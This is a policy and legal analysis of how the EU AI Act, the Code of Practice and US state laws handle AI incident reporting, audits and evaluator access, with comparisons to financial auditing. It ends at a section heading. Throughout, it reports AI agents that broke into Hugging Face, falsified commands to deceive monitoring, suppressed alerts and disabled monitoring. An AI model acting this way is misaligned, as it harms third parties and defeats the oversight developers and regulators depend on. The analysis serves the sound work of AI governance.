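The Code says that outsiders who are given access should have "appropriate" access, but it does not define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues note that it may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these to their three Access Levels. A developer can therefore claim to follow the Code while giving much less access than another signatory. The Code also asks developers to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including its chain of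 thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that using outside experts to test very capable models is an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That goes a little further than Article 55, which requires testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. The expectation of outside testing comes mainly from the Code.

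The Code also sets time limits for a first incident report. They closely follow the limits in Article 73 of the Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency calls.

| Consequence | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
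| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, a developer should then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day limit is the most relevant to the events of July because the Hugging Face break-in was plainly a cyberattack, even if the company's losses may not have amounted to "serious harm to property". OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, so it had until July 25 to report. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, according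 to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public heard. If so, OpenAI met the limit, since it went public on July 21. But the five days start only when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so the limit does not make up for poor monitoring.

### One serious incident from the deployer to the authority

Suppose that, once all the rules for high-risk systems apply, a fire service buys software that ranks emergency calls. A software company built it on another developer's general-purpose model. On March 1, the software ranks a report of smoke in a stairwell as low priority, the crew arrives late and a resident dies. On March 9, the fire service reviews the call and concludes that the ranking probably caused the delay.

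The fire service is the deployer, so Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the software according to the instructions for use. When it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider (the software company), and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. The threshold for reporting a risk is lower. If the fire service has reason to think that the software may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the company and the authority and stop using it.

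The software company must then report to the authority in the country where the death occurred. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it must do this as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death, and within 10 days at most. The start date is open to dispute because the 10 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the fire service learns of the incident on March 9 but doesn't call the company until March 14. If the 10 days start when the fire service becomes aware, the company must report by March 19 and has only five days left. If "where applicable" refers only to a deployer that must report to the authority itself because it can't reach the provider, the deadline is March 24. Under either reading, the fire service should be held responsible for the five-day delay.

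The company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it has little reason to wait. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It has to tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A similar rule would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's rebuild of its package service wiped the agents' message board. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

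The fire service may struggle with its part because it sees only that a crew arrived late, which can have many causes. Suppose the software wrongly downgrades one smoke call in 2,000, and each fire service takes ten such calls a day. One service would see about two errors a year, which it could easily mistake for bad luck. Fifty services would see about 91, enough for someone with all the records to notice a pattern. The software company is in the best position to do that, but most of the 91 errors would harm nobody and so would not be serious incidents. The company would have to collect them through its ordinary monitoring.

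More generally, Sidhu and colleagues write that signs of an incident are often spread across several organisations, and that deployers may be unable to monitor some relevant information, such as the text users supply. Reports from people remain important even where there is automatic monitoring. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest.

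It would be fair to hold the fire service responsible for saving the call record and passing it on quickly, but not for diagnosing the model. Article 26(5) partly blurs this distinction, because the duty to report a serious incident begins when the deployer has "identified" one, which means judging that the AI system contributed to the death. The lower threshold for reporting a risk helps, but a deployer that reports one must also stop using the software. A fire service without enough human dispatchers would be reluctant to conclude that there is a risk.

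The developer of the underlying model may also not learn of an incident, because Article 73 does not require the software company to tell it anything, even if the fault lies in the model. The Code asks developers to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models.

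### What the Omnibus postponed

The fire service does not yet have these duties because a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission also missed the Act's August 2, 2025 deadline for guidance on incident reports. It published only a draft, on September 26, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

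White & Case notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. That chapter contains the deployer's duties in Article 26, but the provider's duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73, which is part of Chapter IX and applies from August 2, 2026. Read literally, the Act requires a provider to report incidents from that date, while a deployer that sees an incident first has no duty under Article 26 to tell the provider until the end of 2027. A provider could also argue that Article 73 covers nothing until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk apply, since those rules are in Chapter III too.

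The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, so a single authority can ask about both the model and the product.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

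The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

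The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those asked, along with several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

It is unclear how binding these first letters were. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, a company can decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones and states that the developer "shall supply" the information. Mondaq and dpa both describe the requests as binding, which is the more natural reading, but a developer that wanted to resist would probably begin by arguing that the title made answering optional.

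On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. (Bloomberg's sources said these questions were sent in October.) According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

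Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is compatible with the officials' statement in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had come forward before disclosing the incidents publicly. Even if each company reports the incidents it considers serious, the regulator may still not know how many there were or which happened in Europe.

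In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers internal tests. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and also exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI would have a serious argument that it is exempt. But a few ran on a public model, and Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest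 that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If an exemption applies, the AI Office will have the least power over internal use, which outsiders also see the least of.

### How much a regulator can learn by asking

Requests for information cost less than putting inspectors inside every developer, can go to 30 companies at once, and expose trade secrets to fewer people. A request can also lead a developer to search its records again, as Anthropic did for METR when it found a fourth break-in, and the Commission can threaten to fine a developer for a careless search.

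But the regulator has to know what to ask. In August it asked how companies monitored their models. A company could answer that by describing its monitoring system without mentioning an alert that its staff had dismissed. The November questions were better because journalists and the companies had by then revealed much of what had happened. Even the question about models becoming harder to monitor followed press reports, probably including The Information's story about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tried to find the source of that story. If developers get better at stopping leaks, a regulator that relies on them will find it harder to know what to ask.

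The AI Office can also learn what to ask through its complaint tool and its confidential whistleblower tool. An engineer who knew about the June alert could have told it which records to request. But many people with such knowledge work in California, and European protections may do little for them if their employer fires them.

Requests are also slow. The Commission was still analysing the August answers in November. Developers' incident reports can arrive much sooner, but they depend on the developer noticing the incident and judging it serious. Replies to requests are also confidential, so a deployer may never learn about a fault the AI Office knows of unless the Office acts on it.

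In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations where necessary. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) similarly argues that authorities and independent evaluators need enforceable access to the evidence for deciding whether to halt a dangerous system.

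Questions alone are not enough, since a regulator that never checks an answer has little chance of catching a false one. But Article 91 lets the Commission demand any information it needs to assess compliance, which may allow better questions than it is known to have asked so far. It could ask a developer for a list of every internal investigation into an agent that went beyond its permissions, including those that staff closed without action, then choose some at random and request the full records. Such a request would have covered the June 27 alert even if the Commission had never heard of it.

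## How American state laws treat incident reports and auditors

American states rely mostly on what AI developers report about themselves. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require the largest developers to explain how they manage serious risks and to report certain incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. In September 2026, California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Two months later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

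### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

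- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

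A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

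These thresholds are high. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did anything like $1 billion in damage, so only the definition's deception clause could cover it. The agents were taking a hacking test, which was not designed to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI. California could argue that the falsified commands METR found were deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that such small and obvious tests did little to make a catastrophe more likely.

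Both arguments are reasonable, which is a problem when a law leaves the developer to decide whether to report. A developer that wrongly decides an incident is not critical risks a penalty only if someone outside finds out about it.

### Reporting deadlines in three states

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

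New York gives developers less time to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a limit of 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Illinois also set a limit of 72 hours, or 24 if the risk of death or serious injury is imminent, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Reports there go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

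| Law | Ordinary deadline | Yearly outside audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | No | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Yes | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |

If all three laws had been in force last summer and had covered what OpenAI's staff learned from the June 27 alert, a 72-hour limit would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face. A 15-day limit would have expired on July 12, during the attack.

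The earlier report would have helped only if someone had acted on it. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a test. Perez finds the same gap in state AI laws generally, which impose duties to report, assess or disclose but do not specify who may stop a system. A short deadline might still have had some effect inside OpenAI, because a manager would have had to read about the alert before signing a report to the state.

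SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so an outside evaluator or a company like Hugging Face could report one. The Office may review these reports but doesn't have to. California's public records law doesn't require it to release developers' reports. From 2027, the Office will publish a yearly summary with the names removed. A bank therefore probably wouldn't learn from the summary that a model it uses is faulty.

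### Misleading statements

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. These rules do not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The ban plausibly covers what a developer tells an evaluator in private, since it isn't limited to published statements. An honest but poorly checked answer, like Anthropic's first reply to METR about the chain of thought, might fail the reasonableness test if the developer could easily have searched its records first. But the evaluator could not sue over such an answer. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

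SB 53's fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and far less than the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit probably has more effect than the fine.

The law also lets a developer cut trade secrets and security details from the documents it must publish, but the developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving away the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. After a failure, an investigator could compare the two versions and check whether the cuts matched the stated reasons.

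### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such a report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

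The protection in this part of SB 53 depends on whom the employee tells. It can cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators or journalists. It might protect the engineer in the earlier example for telling the attorney general about the scoring fault, but it would not cover the conversation with Apollo. That is a serious omission now that developers are inviting evaluators to interview their staff.

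SB 53's whistleblower section does not name outside evaluators either. It seems to cover only the developer's own staff, because it requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights and give them an internal reporting channel. However, the definition does not state whose employee it means, so a METR researcher could arguably be "an employee responsible for assessing" these risks. An evaluator who found a serious danger could report it to the state, but could not count on SB 53 for protection if the developer then sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

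Illinois' law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes. A legislature could fix the gap in California's law fairly easily by protecting anyone who assesses a model under contract and reports to the state, and by adding a developer's appointed evaluators to the list of people its employees may tell.

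### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model when deploying it. The law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or build into other software. Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model of this kind.

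A separate rule in SB 53 partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Office must keep these summaries confidential and limit access to staff who need them. Illinois will require similar summaries. SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, so a developer might comply with a few reassuring paragraphs.

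*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes what to put in reports like these. It covers models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same models. It suggests questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities.** How is the model related to public ones, and where is it much more capable? How does it score on tests relevant to automating AI research? What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it?
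- **Use.** What work does the model do? Does it run for minutes or for days without human direction? What share of changes to the training process for leading models does a human expert review?
- **Safeguards.** How does the company monitor the model, and has it tested whether the model can fool the monitors?
- **Governance.** Who has access, and which uses are forbidden? What does the company plan to do when it sees worrying behaviour?

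The paper takes seriously developers' objections that details of computing use could reveal a new training run to competitors, and that news of a company moving computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. It therefore suggests publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Developers would report test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The paper concedes that confidentiality can't remove the objection that a regulator may find a company's practices worrying, but that possibility is why regulators need the information.

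The questions about autonomy and human review would have been useful before July, because California would have learned how long OpenAI's agents were running without direction and how the company meant to respond to warning signs. But like the European Commission's August questions, the proposal mostly covers how a system is supposed to work. Each summary should also give the number of times agents exceeded their permissions since the previous summary, including cases that staff decided were harmless.

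### Annual audits in Illinois

Soon after SB 53 passed, the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out the law's main weakness. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether a developer complies, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The RAISE Act also relies on disclosure, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), which treats independent verification as the new element in Illinois.

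Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on access, record-keeping and publication for these audits. The duty to publish a safety framework also starts in 2028, and the whistleblower rules start in 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That firm expects the three states' laws to work as a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three.

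An audit of compliance is narrower than an audit of safety, because the developer writes its own framework and can comply with a weak one. The June 27 advice not to stop the run would comply with a framework that lets on-call staff decide whether a test should continue after an alert. But if the framework required a senior manager's approval to continue, the auditor could ask for the approval and report that there was none. An Illinois audit will therefore be more useful if developers write specific commitments, though a developer that expects an audit has a reason to write vague ones.

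The audit rule puts the first duty on the developer, which has to hire the auditor. Responsibility for a wrong audit should depend on why it was wrong. If the developer withheld records, most of the responsibility should be the developer's. If the auditor had the records and didn't read them, or saw a red flag and didn't ask about it, the auditor should have to explain itself. A person harmed by the model could still find it hard to recover damages from the auditor without a contract between them. The same problem has come up in lawsuits against financial auditors.

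### Registered auditors in California

AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open a public register of auditors. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether Anthropic followed its SB 53 framework would probably count, but METR's reviews of sabotage risk probably would not, because they assess how dangerous a model is rather than whether the company obeyed a law.

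A registered auditor must give the audited company a signed report with the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence. The report must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". This list is the most useful part of the law for dividing responsibility because, after a failure, the auditor could not claim that it lacked a record it had never listed as missing, and the developer could not easily claim that the auditor had seen everything. The auditor must keep the report and the evidence for its results for at least 10 years, so a court could examine them years later.

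The auditor is required to give its report only to the developer, which can withhold an unfavourable one. The auditor also cannot compel access. If the developer refuses to hand over its test logs, the auditor can record the refusal or decline the job. Someone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general.

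The independence rules prevent some obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor can't audit its own work, and can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject while at the developer in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate a job with the developer while working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor could apply to the developer soon after signing a favourable report.

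AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees who report that the auditor is breaking the law's rules. This protection does not cover reports that the developer's model is dangerous, which is probably what the public would most want to know.

### Verification organizations and lawsuits

SB 813 lets auditors with expertise in AI risk apply for a more selective status, that of "independent verification organizations". The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set the criteria by January 1, 2028. A verifier may charge a developer market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result. Each year it must report its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature, but it need not report what it found at any particular developer. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and a verifier can see only what the developer agrees to show it.

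An audit under a standard identified through SB 813 can help a developer if someone later sues over harm from its AI. The fact that the audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court can consider it but doesn't have to find that the developer was careful.

An earlier version of the bill would have protected developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if a private body had certified a model before it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The injured person could have rebutted this presumption with evidence, but much of that evidence would have been in the developer's own records. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, but the presumption would have made a certificate count in the developer's favour however little the certifier had seen.

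The argument for giving audits some legal effect is that it rewards developers for being careful. Developers now have little financial reason to pay an outsider to find embarrassing faults. If a thorough audit helps in court, more companies will commission one, and some will fix what it finds. Companies may also be more willing to open their records, since a court should give more weight to an auditor who saw more of them.

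Critics can object that this lets a developer excuse its own mistakes by citing a verifier who saw little of the system. Suppose the developer of the bank's payment agent hires a verifier but leaves out the internal tests in which the agent altered its log. The verifier finds no fault, and when customers lose money, the developer points to the audit. The verifier points to its limited access, and SB 813 creates no new liability for a verifier that misses something. The audit makes the developer look less responsible without shifting that responsibility to the verifier, so the customers may bear the loss.

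How much a clean audit should help depends on how often a careless developer would have passed it. Suppose careful developers pass a shallow audit 95% of the time and careless ones 90%. A court that initially thinks there is a 50% chance the developer was careless should lower its estimate after a pass only to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 0.49

or about 49%. If a deeper audit catches more, so that careless developers pass only 40% of the time, the estimate falls to

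0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed presumption was a bad idea. It would have given both audits the same legal effect.

The final version of SB 813 mostly answers the objection because a court can ask what the verifier saw. The court can also hold an audit against a developer that ignored the findings, since the law makes an audit relevant even if its result was unfavourable. But the court will need the verifier's list of gaps. AB 1405 requires that list only from registered auditors, and the register may open up to a year after the agency sets its criteria for verifiers. The agency could make providing the list a condition of becoming a verifier from the start. Courts should give little weight to an audit if the developer won't disclose the list.

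### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the agents' cyberattacks. No court has tested the allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. He also claims the company created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the public's rights or safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking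 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

Both claims avoid the main difficulty with SB 53, because neither requires California to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident. The state can argue that OpenAI's public promises of safe testing were deceptive even if the attack was far from a catastrophe. The June 27 alert could be important evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI could answer that those staff did not expect an attack on another company.

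The dispute over evidence is at least as relevant to the division of responsibility. Bonta opened an investigation in September and later that month served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during tests but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI replied with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

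If that is accurate, California received less with a subpoena than METR did by invitation. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI set the limits of METR's work and a company facing a possible lawsuit has good reason to let its lawyers control the answers. Still, California can ask a judge to enforce its demands, which METR could not, and it can ask about the decisions of OpenAI's staff, which METR's agreement left out.

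OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major developer has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI also published a framework in September for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and said it would favour transparency even when unsure how significant an incident was.

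The lawsuit could lead other developers to publish less, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. But a state can't reasonably promise to ignore dangerous conduct just because the company described it in a blog post. It would be better to require disclosure, so that candid companies are not at a disadvantage, and to treat prompt reporting as a reason for a lower penalty. SB 53 bases its penalty on the severity of the violation and does not mention whether the developer came forward.

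A federal law could make these duties the same in every state. Congress was still debating AI rules when California sued, and Reuters reported that some members had proposed a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. If Congress overrode the state laws and required only disclosure, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.

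## Financial auditors and medical device certifiers

Courts have rarely had to decide what AI auditors owe to people who rely on their work. They have been deciding this for financial auditors since at least 1931, and for medical device certifiers for more than a decade. Both kinds of overseer work largely from records they get from the company they are examining. At Wirecard, a German payments company, and PIP, a French maker of breast implants, those records helped hide a fraud for years.

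### Managers' statements and auditors' evidence

A company's managers are responsible for its accounts. They keep the books and prepare the financial statements, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. If managers invent a sale and the auditor misses it, the auditor may have done a poor job, but the managers made the false statement.

Auditors ask managers to confirm important facts in writing, for example that they have handed over all the financial records and disclosed any fraud they know of. These management representations are a form of attestation. The PCAOB, which sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, counts them as evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. For example, under an older version of its standard, if a company did business with a firm owned by one of its directors, the auditor first examined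 the dealings itself, then got a written statement from the managers even if everything seemed properly disclosed.

The written statement is still useful because managers who sign it can't easily claim later that they misunderstood a question, and because the auditor ordinarily can't give a clean opinion if they refuse to sign. But financial auditors aren't allowed to base an opinion on the managers' word alone, whereas Apollo may publish something an employee said once OpenAI has attested to it.

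American law also forbids a company's officers and directors to mislead its auditor, either by making a false statement or by leaving out a fact when the omission makes a true statement misleading. The ban also covers people acting under their direction, such as a bookkeeper who knowingly hands over a forged invoice on a manager's orders. California's SB 53 has no equivalent rule specifically about misleading AI evaluators.

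These rules don't guarantee that auditors investigate further when they should. According to *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the American securities regulator (SEC), PCAOB inspectors consistently find that auditors respond weakly to red flags, and some auditors had only asked questions.

### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

An auditor who can't examine something important has a scope limitation. If the gap affects only part of the accounts, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are fair except for that part. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer and gives no opinion. A fire that destroyed the records of one of a retailer's 40 shops might lead to a qualified opinion. A retailer that forbids its auditor to contact its main bank should expect a disclaimer.

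A disclaimer differs from an adverse opinion, which an auditor gives when it has seen enough to conclude that the accounts are wrong. In a disclaimer about the bank's payment agent, the evaluator would say that it reached no conclusion about log tampering because the developer withheld its internal tests.

Listed American companies have a strong reason to avoid both outcomes, because the SEC generally does not accept accounts when the auditor has limited its opinion in this way. This avoids the dilemma Buck describes for AI overseers. The auditor does not have to guess what the company is hiding or penalize it for silence, because the regulator already gives the company a reason to disclose. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually release its model regardless of what the evaluator could not examine.

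### Reporting illegal acts to the board and the SEC

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, requires auditors of listed companies to use procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting certain illegal acts. These are acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts. Under Section 10A(b), the auditor must also respond to information suggesting that an illegal act may have occurred, in these steps:

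1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the audit committee, the group of board members who oversee the audit, knows about it.
3. If the act materially affects the accounts and management has not dealt with it properly, the auditor reports to the full board when it expects to have to resign or depart from its standard opinion.
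4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

Investors and the company can't sue the auditor over what it writes in this report. FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences* describes Section 10A as a powerful but rarely used enforcement tool.

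A similar rule would help an AI evaluator that finds something alarming but has signed a confidentiality agreement. Under such a rule, an evaluator that learned of OpenAI's June 27 alert could have told management, then the board, and finally a regulator. But the one-day deadlines start only after the auditor reports to the full board, and the earlier steps could have taken much of the two weeks before the attack. The trigger would also have to be different, because agents leaving notes for each other on an internal server may be dangerous without being illegal or affecting a company's accounts.

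### Who can sue an auditor

In 1931, New York's highest court decided *Ultramares v. Touche*. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent, and its books included more than $700,000 in invented sales. The court held that Ultramares, which had lent the importer money, could not recover its loss by showing that the auditors were negligent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that allowing such claims would expose auditors to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Auditors could still be liable for fraud if they certified accounts without genuinely believing them. Some American states have since allowed a wider group to sue auditors for negligence.

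The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a similar limit in *Caparo v. Dickman* in 1990. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity and then taken over the company. It claimed that Fidelity's audited accounts reported a profit when the company had made a loss. The judges held that auditors owe a duty to the company and to its shareholders as a body, so that the shareholders can supervise the managers. Auditors do not normally owe a duty to someone deciding whether to buy shares, even if they could foresee that investors would read the accounts.

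Both rulings protect auditors from claims by people they have never dealt with, but leave many people who rely on an audit without compensation. A bank that chose an AI model because of a published evaluation would be in much the same position as Caparo, unless the evaluator had done the work for that bank or knew the bank would rely on it for that purpose.

American federal law also limits how much an auditor pays when several parties are responsible for a securities fraud. Under joint and several liability, an investor can collect the whole loss from any one of them. Since 1995, such liability has generally applied only to those who knowingly broke the law. Others pay according to their share of responsibility. A careless auditor usually owes nothing under the main anti-fraud rule, which requires at least recklessness.

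Suppose investors lose $100 million, and a jury assigns 80% of the responsibility to the managers and 20% to the auditor. The auditor can owe the full $100 million if it knew about the fraud, but owes $20 million if it was only reckless. If the managers can't pay, a reckless auditor's share can rise by up to half, to $30 million, with an exception for some small investors. The investors then bear the other $70 million, even though the managers deceived them too.

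### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

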